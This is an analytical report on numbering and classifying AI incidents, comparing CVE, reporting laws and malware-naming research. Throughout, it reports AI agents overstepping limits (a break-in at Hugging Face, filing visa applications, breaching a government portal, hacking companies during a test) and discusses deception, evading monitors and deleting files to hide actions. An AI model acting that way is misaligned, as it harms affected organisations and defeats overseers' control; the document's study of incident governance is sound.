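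CPO Magazine reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, later called the episode a "workflow issue" with contract paperwork and told a conference that the government had never shown any intention of ending the funding. If he is right, paperwork at a single agency nearly cut off the funding for a list that people use around the world.

A lapse could have stopped new numbers from being issued, though the existing ones would have remained. Some private companies reserved blocks of numbers as a precaution, according to a daily.dev summary of reporting by CSO Online. As a longer-term solution, a new non-profit, the CVE Foundation, proposed to take over the programme and fund it with public and private money.

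CISA wanted to keep its role. Andersen's blog post *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program* says that the programme's future "belongs to CISA". CISA argued that whoever leads CVE must be free of conflicts of interest and neutral between vendors. That is a fair objection to private funding, since the donors could include companies whose products have flaws on the list, but CISA's own funding had caused the scare.

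The EU launched its own vulnerability database through ENISA, but the database still relies on CVE. *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database* (2026) examined 1,510 entries for vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting and 1,291 for vulnerabilities that ENISA or Europe's national response teams had coordinated. All of them had CVE numbers. ENISA is also seeking a bigger role inside CVE. In April 2026, one of its officials hoped the agency would become one of the programme's top-level Roots by early 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program*.

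The immediate danger to CVE's funding has passed. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated their contract and that CVE appears to have moved to a protected line in CISA's budget. But even board members could not see the contract's details.

Members of Congress then tried to give CVE a basis in law. Nextgov/FCW's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) describes a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill that would formally place CVE under CISA and create a 15-member board. CISA's director would appoint the rotating members after considering outside recommendations, and could dismiss a member only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The House did not vote on the proposal in its first attempt because, on 30 June, it rejected the rule for debating the whole bill.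 *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in August CISA officials said a legal basis could strengthen the programme, but warned against rules that would stop it adapting.

CISA has proposed its own changes to CVE's governance, participation, data systems and records. The main reason is the volume of new vulnerabilities, according to *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026). CVE had published more than 67,000 records by mid-September 2026 and expected 96,000 by the end of the year, as researchers used AI to find flaws faster.

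Beardsley liked much of the proposed law but worried that if CVE became explicitly part of the US government, other countries might set up their own systems, "re-Balkanizing" the numbering after more than 25 years of work to unify it. But he also pointed out that other countries cooperate happily with NASA.

### One list or many

The GCVE initiative, an alternative to CVE, announced its numbering system on 16 April 2025, the day after MITRE's warning became public. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, runs GCVE and funds it jointly with the EU.

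Under GCVE, each participating organisation receives its own number and can then issue identifiers without asking anyone (Dulaunoy, 2026, *GCVE*). The recommended form is GCVE, followed by the organisation's number, the year and a unique number. GCVE reserves organisation number 0 for existing CVEs, so Log4Shell would be GCVE-0-2021-44228. The vulnerability database VulDB is number 100, and it turned its entry VDB-305076 into GCVE-100-305076 (VulDB, *Global CVE Allocation System*). Seven numbering authorities joined between June and August 2026, including the Linux company SUSE (GCVE, 2026).

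This arrangement has no central queue, and no single funder can stop the numbering. If one organisation's server fails, the others can still publish. GCVE does keep one central file, a signed directory of participants, but it is much smaller and easier to copy than a vulnerability database.

The drawback is that two organisations can give the same vulnerability different identifiers. Dulaunoy treats this partly as an advantage, because one identifier might cover the original flaw and another a patch or the flaw's effect on a particular product. A record can list its relationships to other records, but somebody has to notice them first, and Dulaunoy lists stronger guidance on duplicates and conflicting records as future work. Until two records of the same flaw are linked, readers have to work out for themselves that they match, as MITRE's staff did before CVE.

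A shared list can contain duplicates too. At its August meeting, the CVE board asked a small group to review how the programme should handle duplicates, scope and credit when AI systems find vulnerabilities. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, AI companies can assign numbers to flaws they find in other suppliers' products, but they must check for duplicates. They may not number a flaw if the product's supplier is itself a numbering authority. Otherwise, they must contact the supplier and let it choose who assigns the number. If nobody has assigned one after 72 hours, the AI company may do so.

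For AI incidents, duplicate identifiers look like a bigger risk than a backlog of incidents waiting for one. OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and the AI Incident Database (AIID) all had reason to describe the July break-in. If each had issued its own number, readers would have needed a list showing that all four referred to the same event. A shared list could easily handle the volume, since CVE now publishes more records in two days than AIID had incidents in late 2022.

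The funding risk remains, but reducing it doesn't require several numbering systems. Several organisations could keep copies of one list and share its cost, and many could issue numbers from it, as they do in CVE. If one funder withdrew, the numbers would still mean the same thing.

### What companies must report

Companies would be more likely to use a shared number if the law required one. Several laws already require reports of AI incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the main ones, and ETSI reprints the EU's rules for high-risk systems.

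| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider, to authorities in the country where the incident occurred | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, and 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, the most powerful general-purpose models | The developer, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
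| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models, to the state | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models, to the state | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |

Illinois has passed a law much like New York's, which also takes effect in 2027. The EU has a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code sets more specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

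None of the AI Act, its code of practice, SB 53 and the RAISE Act requires a shared identifier. SB 53 does require a report close to the very short kind that would suit a shared identifier. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved a company's internal use of a model, so an identifier would add only one more line.

The laws require a company to decide whether an event is a "serious incident" or a "critical safety incident". These terms are class names of a kind, but they mostly separate events by severity. An agent that causes a death through recklessness and a chatbot that causes one through a factual error could both be serious incidents, so the term would not help anyone find cases of misalignment.

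The thresholds also differ. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities about it, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A count of mandatory reports in California would therefore leave out one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, which a count of reports to the AI Office would include.

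OpenAI may not have had to notify the EU. The Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and Fischer and Presta point out that the break-in led to none of these. European Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. The AI Office nevertheless judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

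The gaps let companies largely decide when to tell people. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

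GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This would cover cases like the Hugging Face break-in. Different authorities would also receive more reports about the same event, which would make a shared number more useful.

### An industry exchange and a federal process

Two American proposals from 2026 could fill some of the gaps in the laws. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, asked for comments on a draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would report AI security incidents to the exchange, which would look for common causes and publish recommendations.

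Under the draft, members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, and four business days to report an incident to the exchange. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days, unless security, legal or investigative reasons prevented it. A number issued when a member reports an incident to the exchange could link that confidential report to the public one.

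The Linux Foundation, a leading member of the alliance, promised that no single vendor would control SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped write the draft. But OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had caused the incidents that prompted much of the concern, did not belong to the alliance, so the exchange would have lacked both companies. SAFE was still a proposal at that point, and there was no sign of how many companies would follow it.

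In October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications on a live government website, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

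The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Its main term, "super intelligence control incident", means that an agent, without being told to, takes a significant action that undermines the limits or oversight its operator set up. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

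"Control incident" is a more useful class name for researchers than "serious incident", because it describes what the agent did. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident, and the Hugging Face break-in fits the definition too. Coders would still have to decide which actions are "significant". They would also need to know whether an attacker had directed the agent, since the guidance excludes incidents caused primarily by an attack such as a prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that the agent reads). Investigators can often determine that cause from logs, without establishing the agent's motive.

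In early November the federal reporting process was still being designed. At the end of that month, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents. The task force's demand for immediate disclosure therefore has political weight, but it is doubtful that companies are legally required to comply.

### Five candidates for assigning the numbers

An independent database, a standards body, a government agency, an industry exchange or the developers themselves could issue identifiers for AI incidents. The table gives a judgement of each, based on existing organisations and proposals.

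| Candidate | Neutrality | Access to confidential facts | Speed | Funding | Power to require use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent database, such as AIID | High | Low | Slow if it waits for press reports | Needs outside support | None |
| Standards body, such as ETSI | Fairly high, though companies take part | Low | Slow | Could come from members | None, unless a law adopts its standard |
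| Government agency, such as CISA or the AI Office | Independent of developers, but open to political pressure | High where the law requires reports | Hours to weeks | Public, and can lapse | Strong within its own territory |
| Industry exchange, such as SAFE | Depends on who joins and pays | High for members' incidents | Four business days in the draft | Could come from members | Over members only |
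| Developers | Low | Highest | Immediate, once they detect the incident | Their own | Over their own reports only |

AIID has the most experience deciding whether reports concern the same event, and no developer controls it. But it works mainly from published reports, so it could not have assigned a number to the visa applications when Anthropic found them, or linked the notice Anthropic sent the State Department to the company's later public report.

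A standards body is better suited to writing the rules than to issuing numbers every day. ETSI has already defined an identifier for AI incidents without creating a way to assign one. ETSI could set the format and the counting rule and leave assigning the identifiers to others.

Unlike CARO, which had no power over antivirus companies, a government agency can require companies to put a number on every report. But its authority ends at the border, and a company may not want to give an American agency confidential details of an incident in Europe, or a European agency details of one in America. The CVE scare also shows that government funding can be unreliable. New York is setting up an office to monitor AI incidents and enforce the RAISE Act, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). If New York, California, Illinois and the EU each numbered incidents,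 a single incident could have four official numbers.

An exchange could receive reports of incidents early if the right companies joined. SAFE's drafters included Hugging Face, a victim of the most prominent incident, and Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. These interests don't disqualify the exchange, but outsiders would want to know who decides whether two reports concern the same event when members disagree.

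Developers can number incidents fastest and know the most about them, but they also have the clearest reason to number as few as possible. CVE accepts the same conflict of interest among software suppliers because they follow common rules and other people can request a number. AI incidents need these protections even more, because an outsider can often show that a vulnerability exists by testing the product, but the developer may be the only one with the transcripts that show what an agent did.

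The best arrangement would therefore divide the work much as CVE does. Developers would reserve numbers for their own incidents, and an independent organisation would keep the list, merge duplicates and issue numbers when a developer refused. AIID would be a natural choice if it had secure funding and a way to handle confidential reports. Governments would require the number on their forms without running the list.

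CVE's 72-hour rule could help when a developer refuses to number an incident. An affected organisation could ask the developer for a number, and if none came within 72 hours, it could get one from the independent organisation. The developer would still have the first chance to number its own incident but could not stop others from numbering it.

### Why a developer may prefer a mild name

A company that describes its own failure has reasons to choose a mild term. "Unexpected activity" is less alarming to customers than "deception" and less likely to trigger a legal duty. A company that calls an event a "critical safety incident" effectively admits that a deadline applies. Anthropic first described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, and changed its view six weeks later. It published the evidence for the change, so the change doesn't prove that it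 chose the milder term on purpose. But an outsider reading the first report could not have known whether the description was an honest mistake or was chosen to suit the company.

Identifiers avoid this problem because they have no tone. A company can accept a number without accepting anyone's account of what happened. It can still influence the record by deciding what counts as a single incident, or by not requesting a number. A shared rule for counting incidents, and an independent organisation that can assign numbers when no one else does, would limit both. Class names need a further safeguard, such as a record that lists the developer's term and an outside investigator's term side by side, each with its source, so that neither replaces the other.

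Liability is a harder obstacle, since a company may prefer to write nothing down. Hoefer points out that a candid report can show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. This information helps other developers prevent a repeat, but it can also help a prosecutor or someone suing the company. A shared number could slightly increase that risk by making it easier to collect every document about one incident. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

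GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection for candid, early reports. A US law already protects companies from liability when they share data about cybersecurity threats. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend that protection to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). As of early November, a temporary measure kept it in force only until 11 December 2026. For AI incidents, the protection could cover the contents of a report but not the conduct it describes, so that a company couldn't escape responsibility for an incident by reporting it first.

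Companies may also say they cannot publish a number while the details are confidential. CVE has dealt with this for years by letting numbering authorities reserve a number before publishing the record. OpenAI often reserves one once it has confirmed a vulnerability and begun work on a fix, and shares it with the person who reported the problem. The number stays reserved until disclosure.

The same method could work for AI incidents:

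1. The developer detects an incident and reserves a number without publishing a description.
2. It puts the number in its notices to the affected organisations and to each regulator.
3. It uses the number again in its public report, even if it withholds the names of those affected.

Two regulators could then tell that they had reports of the same incident by comparing numbers, without sending each other the contents.

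A developer cannot number an incident it has not noticed. Anthropic's model sent its false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but according to Hoefer the company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. If the police had investigated the tip in August, they would have needed a number from somebody else, and the keeper of the list would later have had to merge the two entries.

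A GCVE-style number identifies the organisation that issued it, so a number from Anthropic's own series would reveal that an incident involved Anthropic before the company was ready to say so. Random numbers from a single shared series, like those MITRE used for malware outbreaks, would hide who had reserved each number and how many each developer had reserved.

Reserved numbers help the public only if someone eventually publishes the records. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires the state to publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. If the state left out the reserved numbers, a reader who knew of ten incidents from the news could not tell how many of them were included in a published total of twelve.

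## What inconsistent names do to research

A researcher who wants to know whether AI agents are becoming more deceptive has to combine records from organisations that name failures in different ways. Malware researchers have had the same problem for years, and some have measured how much inconsistent names distort their results.

In *Finding Non-trivial Malware Naming Inconsistencies*, Maggi, Bellini and colleagues (2011) compared the names that Microsoft, Kaspersky, Avast and Antiy gave to the same 98,798 malware samples in September 2010. They ignored the wording of the names and looked only at which samples each company grouped together. If one company called a set of samples "backdoor" and another called exactly the same set "trojan", the names counted as consistent, because anyone could translate one into the other.

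A weak inconsistency arises when one company divides the samples more finely than another. Antiy, for example, sorted the samples of a backdoor called Rst into five groups, while Kaspersky kept them in one. A researcher can still compare the two companies' classifications by combining Antiy's five groups. In a strong inconsistency, each company separates some samples that the other puts together, so researchers cannot use a table of equivalent names to translate between them.

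Exact matches were more common than inconsistencies, but the strong inconsistencies were large. Even when Maggi and colleagues ignored overlaps that covered less than 40 percent of either group, strong inconsistencies linked 18 to 54 groups on average, depending on the pair of companies. In one part of the data, Kaspersky put 50 samples in a single group, while Microsoft split them among eight, including worms, trojans and a password stealer. The companies agreed no better on broad types, such as "worm", than on families.

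Researchers may not be able to set aside the groups that don't match between companies and work with the rest. When Maggi and colleagues traced one company's group to its counterparts at another company, and then traced those back, they found more groups at the first company. They concluded that researchers were not guaranteed to find a self-contained part of the data in which the two companies' names could be matched. They also cautioned other researchers about using such names as the correct answers when testing new software.

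### Six AI incidents, two laboratories

Suppose that two AI laboratories have each classified the same six incidents:

| Laboratory | Class | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reward hacking | 1, 2, 3 |
| A | Deception | 4, 5, 6 |
| B | Faking test results | 1, 2 |
| B | Evading monitors | 3, 4 |
| B | Lying to people | 5, 6 |

The inconsistency is strong because no combination of Laboratory B's classes gives the same three incidents that Laboratory A classifies as deception. B's "lying to people" covers only two of them. Adding "evading monitors" brings in the remaining one, but also incident 3, which A considers reward hacking.

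Maggi and colleagues put numbers on such disagreements in two ways. Their scatter measure is the average number of the other side's classes that a class is spread across. Each of A's classes is spread across two of B's, so A's average is 2. Two of B's classes fall inside a single class of A's and the other is spread across two, so B's average is 4/3. The scatter measure is the mean of the two averages:

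½ × (2 + 4/3) ≈ 1.67

The naming distance compares each class with the most similar class on the other side. It takes all the incidents in either class and works out what fraction of them the two classes do not share. "Reward hacking" and "faking test results" contain three incidents between them and share two, so the distance is 1/3. The distance for "evading monitors" is 3/4, and for each of the other classes it is 1/3. The measure again averages each side and then takes the mean:

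½ × [(1/3 + 1/3)/2 + (1/3 + 3/4 + 1/3)/3] ≈ 0.40

A distance of 0 would mean that the two laboratories had grouped the incidents identically.

Suppose instead B had only split A's first class, sorting the incidents as {1, 2}, {3} and {4, 5, 6}. The scatter measure falls to 1.25 and the distance to 0.25. Combining B's first two classes gives exactly A's "reward hacking" class.

The two measures do not always distinguish the kinds of inconsistency. If B put every incident in a class of its own, the scatter would be 2 and the distance about 0.67. Both are worse than in the crossing case, yet anyone could combine B's classes to get A's. A researcher should check whether the groups cross before giving up on two sets of labels.

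That check requires knowing that both laboratories classified the same six incidents. Maggi and colleagues could identify matching samples because each had a file hash, but AI laboratories have no equivalent for incidents. An outsider with only the totals (two groups of three from A and three groups of two from B) could not tell whether the laboratories disagreed about the same incidents or had seen different ones.

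### Repairing malware labels by vote

Antivirus companies kept their own names for malware, so researchers wrote software to reconcile them. AVClass, released in 2016, takes the names that many antivirus products give a file, removes generic words, replaces known aliases and picks the most common family name. *AVCLASS2* (Sebastián and Caballero, 2020) extended it to collect other information from the names, such as what the malware does and what type of file it is. AVClass2 turns both "downldr" and "dloader" into "downloader". By default it ignores "trojan", because companies now use that word for anything without a more specific class.

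Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *ClarAVy*, found that AVClass often mistook unrelated words for aliases. AVClass can treat two names as aliases when one of them nearly always appears alongside the other. But a rare name may always appear with a common one without meaning the same thing. For names with quite different spellings, ClarAVy requires the relationship to hold in both directions. If n(i) is the number of files for which some product used name i, and n(i, j) is the number for which both names appeared, ClarAVy treats the names as aliases only when

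n(i, j) / n(i) > 0.95 and n(i, j) / n(j) > 0.95

Each name must also have appeared for more than 1,000 files.

ClarAVy also counts matching names from related antivirus products as one vote, because some products license their scanning engine from another company. In addition, it estimates which families each product tends to confuse.

Testing these tools requires files whose families are known from another source. In *MOTIF*, Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) assembled 3,095 such files from reports by 14 security organisations whose analysts had examined the malware in detail. The files belong to 454 families with 968 aliases in total, including 15 for WannaCry.

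A majority vote among antivirus products, which researchers had long assumed was highly accurate, gave the right name for only 38 percent of the MOTIF files. The majority was right for 1,178 files and wrong for 719, and the other 1,198 had no majority. Researchers usually discard files without a majority, and on the files that remained the vote was 62.10 percent accurate.

MOTIF is a hard test because it contains a lot of malware from targeted attacks, which antivirus companies see less often. But leaving out the files attributed to those attackers raised the accuracy only to 68 percent. In the 2025 comparison, accuracy on all the MOTIF files was 64.16 percent for ClarAVy and 54.09 percent for the best version of AVClass. For 18.64 percent of the files, none of the antivirus products gave the right family name, so no method of counting votes could have found it.

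AVClass had done much better in earlier tests. On an older collection called Malheur, it scored 0.94 out of 1 on a common measure of how well software groups files into families, compared with 0.72 on MOTIF. This is probably partly because Malheur's "correct" labels came from a majority vote of antivirus products, so the test was largely comparing that vote with AVClass's own.

### Why shared errors survive a vote

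Voting corrects mistakes when they are independent. Suppose three products each choose between two families and are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If two of them use the same engine, they always outvote the third, and the accuracy drops to 80 percent.

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of agreement is wrong in *AndroTruth*. They collected 8,172 samples of Android malware whose family labels came from experts' reports, and ran AVClass2 and ClarAVy on the samples' antivirus scan results. Both tools named a family for 7,243 of the samples. For 1,838 of these, or 25.38 percent, they agreed on the same wrong family. When the two tools agreed, they were wrong about 31 percent of the time.

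A second tool adds little assurance here because both tools use the same scans. For instance, AVClass2 wrongly assigned 209 samples of the Ghostclicker family to another family, Hiddad, and ClarAVy did the same with 201. Kaspersky mislabeled 124 in the same way.

The experts could be wrong too. In their reports on the same sample, Kaspersky called it Youzicheng and IBM called it Cookiethief. Bai and colleagues left the sample out because they could not tell which was right. They left out only four samples for this reason, so open conflict between experts was rare.

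The errors carried over into research that relied on the labels. Bai and colleagues trained two programs to recognise malware families. The programs were more than 96 percent accurate when trained on the experts' labels, but at most 60 percent accurate when trained on labels from the automated tools.

The kind of labelling mistake mattered as well as the number. When Bai and colleagues randomly changed as many of the experts' labels as ClarAVy had got wrong, one of the programs still reached 88 percent. With ClarAVy's real labels for the same files, it reached 62 percent. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but a program repeatedly given Ghostclicker files labelled as Hiddad will learn to treat the two as the same.

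The programs were much better at grouping samples from the same family than at naming the family. Automated labels are therefore more useful to researchers who only need to know which samples belong together than to those who need the right name.

### The overlap between AI incident databases

The main public collections of AI incidents, which are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor, also index similar public reports by different methods, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). If all three contain the same event, they may simply have picked up the same news story.

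AI incident databases report very different totals. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) gives 905 incidents for AIAAIC and 657 for AIID on 5 May 2024. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 AIID had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Someone looking for "the number of AI incidents" could find a figure about six times as high in the OECD's monitor as in AIID.

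Much of the gap comes from how each database groups articles. AIID's editors decide which reports belong together. The OECD's monitor groups them automatically, processing the news in four-day windows, so it may count an article that appears a week after the first reports as a separate event. A death, the lawsuit that follows and the settlement can easily become three entries. The monitor also picks up articles about general patterns rather than particular incidents.

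In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three databases to study what companies tell investors about AI risks. After removing duplicates and OECD entries that reported no actual harm, they had 9,001 incidents since 2016. AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872, and the other 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor alone. Leaving out the monitor would therefore remove about two thirds of the incidents, but including it makes a study depend heavily on automatic sorting.

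The databases also use the same field names to mean different things. When hackers exploited an AI system at Meta, AIID listed both the hackers and Meta as "deployers". For this reason, Allmendinger and colleagues reclassify the companies using the definition in the EU's AI Act. Combining the databases' own fields to count incidents by deployer would mix different meanings of the term.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker as a reclassification of AIID's records, so a pattern that appears in both AIID and the tracker counts as only one finding.

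The tracker is still useful because MIT's team has a language model classify every incident in the collection in the same way, by cause, type of risk and harm. Nobody has applied AIID's own taxonomies to all of the database's incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

The team's comparison of the model's harm ratings with human experts' ratings shows little about rare classes, because a model could miss every case of misalignment and still agree with the experts on nearly all incidents. Researchers who want to study misalignment with the tracker would need to know how many of the known cases it finds.

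### How a false trend appears

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count of incidents mixes up how much people use AI, how often it causes harm per use, and how much of the harm anyone reports. Duplicate entries add a fourth factor:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported × entries per reported harm

Suppose people use AI as much as before and it is no more dangerous. If the share of harms that get reported doubles, and each reported harm produces an average of 1.5 entries instead of one, the number of entries triples.

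Something like this happened when Mengesha and colleagues looked for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The table compares their findings for 2024 and 2025.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times as many |
| The same, without duplicates and articles about general patterns | 1 | 3 | 3 times as many |
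| Matching incidents in AIID | 2 | 12 | 6 times as many |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harmful responses per 100 conversations about suicide or self-harm | 60 | 33 | Down by almost half |

The last two rows are rough estimates that apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence in them. If the estimates are about right, the harm grew because many more people had such conversations, even though each conversation became safer. Someone who saw only the first row would conclude that chatbots had become far more dangerous in a year.

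One of the 12 incidents in the AIID row for 2025 is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. When Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harms behind each entry, the estimated total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two broad entries, including the one based on OpenAI's statement, account for nearly all of the increase.

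Changing a class name can have the same effect without any new entries. When Anthropic reclassified its models' break-ins as misalignment, a researcher counting misalignment incidents in the company's reports would have seen a rise from zero in July to four in September, although all four had happened by July.

Shared identifiers would remove duplicates from such counts, but they would not correct for changes in reporting. NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation already combines several reports of the same event into one incident. Even so, NASA warns that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often incidents happen or to establish a stable trend, according to *The Agent Incident Registry*. If new laws make AI companies report more incidents in 2027, the totals will rise even if their systems behave as before.

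### Can language models match the reports later?

If a language model can read thousands of reports and work out which ones belong together, organisations might not need to agree on names at all. Researchers could leave everyone to write as they please and sort it out afterwards. Allmendinger and colleagues did much of this for the three databases:

1. They joined records that cited the same AIID incident number or the same article.
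2. They collected records with similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart.
3. They had a language model divide each collection into separate incidents.
4. They had it compare pairs of records that might still belong together, and merged a pair only if at least two of three runs agreed.

The model was told to keep records apart when in doubt, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This is sensible, but it means the remaining errors will tend to make the total too high.

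*Scheming in the wild* (2026) used a similar approach on 895 social media reports of AI systems apparently scheming. Software first combined posts that described an event in similar language. It then merged groups within a 60-day window if they were about the same product and kind of action, such as Claude deleting data, and their wording was similar enough. People checked 14 widely shared incidents by hand. According to the paper, the method could miss duplicates or combine separate incidents. For example, if Claude deleted two people's files in the same month and they complained in similar words, the software might well count them as one incident.

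These projects show that matching public reports afterwards is practical, at a scale that would have been too expensive by hand. But they also used existing names. Allmendinger and colleagues began with AIID's incident numbers, which are shared identifiers. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) treats matching as a search for the existing AIID incident that a new report belongs to, so somebody must already have created the incident entry.

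Matching by date can also fail when an investigation takes long. For example, Anthropic's assessment of the UK AI Security Institute's test came out 80 days after the institute's report. If a database dated its records by publication, a search limited to 45 days might not compare the two.

#### Matching events and matching classes

Once people agree on where an event begins and ends, there is usually a right answer to whether two reports describe the same one. A language model can look for that answer by comparing the dates, systems and people involved. Whether one laboratory's "deception" is the same as another's "oversight gaming" depends on how each laboratory defines its term. If the two categories only partly overlap, as in the example of the six incidents, there is no correct translation between them for even a perfect model to find.

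For classes, a more useful approach is to have a model ignore the old labels and reclassify every incident under one set of definitions. Allmendinger and colleagues did this using the 24 types of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Reclassifying gets around even strong inconsistency if the original descriptions are detailed enough. This is probably the best argument against insisting that everyone adopt the same class names now.

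They checked the labels from the main model, Claude Opus 5.5, against those of a human coder and a smaller Claude model. Opus agreed closely with the human on 100 incidents (kappa of 0.92 across all the labels) and well with the smaller model (kappa of about 0.9 for the type of risk). The human check is better evidence, because two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes, as AVClass2 and ClarAVy did.

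Researchers who reclassify everything must also decide how finely to divide the incidents, and this can change the main finding. Allmendinger and colleagues measured how often companies had failed to tell investors about the kind of risk behind an incident, either beforehand or in their next regular filing. The figure was 50 percent of incidents with 24 types of risk, 42 percent with seven broader domains, and 26 percent if a mention of any AI harm counted as disclosure. They published all three figures, so readers can see how much the choice matters. If three research teams had each used their own taxonomy and published one figure, they would have seemed to disagree about the companies.

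#### Facts that nobody published

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), AIID and the OECD's monitor mostly record high-level information from public sources. Outsiders cannot analyse reports that stay inside a company. A language model cannot supply the missing facts, just as no method of counting antivirus products' votes could recover a malware family name that none of them had given.

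In the case of the visa applications, for example, a very capable model with only Anthropic's vague public report might have guessed that a State Department record concerned the same event, but it could equally have connected the report to another agency's form. If the report and the record had shared a number, a simple text search would have linked them.

Using a model to reclassify incidents has the same problem. Telling recklessness from an honest mistake may require the transcript of what an agent did and the instructions it received. If the developer keeps these private, the model has only the developer's summary to work from, and will tend to repeat the developer's description of the incident under a different label.

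Language models therefore weaken the case for common class names more than the case for common identifiers. Researchers can redo a classification whenever they have a better scheme, as long as they still have the facts, but without a common identifier they cannot reliably link a public report to a confidential one that shares no other details with it.

### What a fixed taxonomy can hide

Agreeing on class names too early also hides new kinds of failure, because people who have to choose from a fixed list will put them in whichever existing class fits least badly, and nobody searching the list will find them. Sebastián and Caballero call building a complete, closed taxonomy of malware "a futile effort" because malware keeps changing. They think standards such as MAEC had few users partly because the fixed vocabularies did not always meet analysts' needs.

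Software is not a dependable safeguard. Joyce and colleagues trained three programs on MOTIF's larger families and tested whether they would flag malware from 131 families that were not in the training data. One flagged none of it. The one that found the most caught 38 percent, and most of its alarms were false.

An AI taxonomy could hide misalignment by grouping it with accidental failures. Allmendinger and colleagues gave their model rules that require it to choose one main type of risk for each incident. One type, which is close to misalignment, covers an AI system that acts against its users' or operators' intent in pursuit of an objective. Another covers a lack of capability or robustness, with "an agent deleting files" as an example. That example fits an agent that deletes the wrong folder by accident, but if the model applied it literally, an agent that deletes files to hide what it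 has done could end up in the same class.

The break-in at Hugging Face would also be hard to classify. It could go under an AI system pursuing its own goals or under risks from several agents interacting, but the rules allow only one category. Whichever category the model assigned, a search for the other would miss one of the most important cases of 2026.

AVClass2 avoids some of this by keeping words it does not recognise. If an antivirus company starts using a new name, the tool marks it as unknown and can still include it in the results. Another part of the software looks for words that often appear together and suggests additions to the taxonomy. Sebastián and Caballero call this an open taxonomy. An AI incident database could do the same by letting coders answer "none of these" and describe the behaviour in their own words, then regularly reviewing those answers for recurring behaviours.

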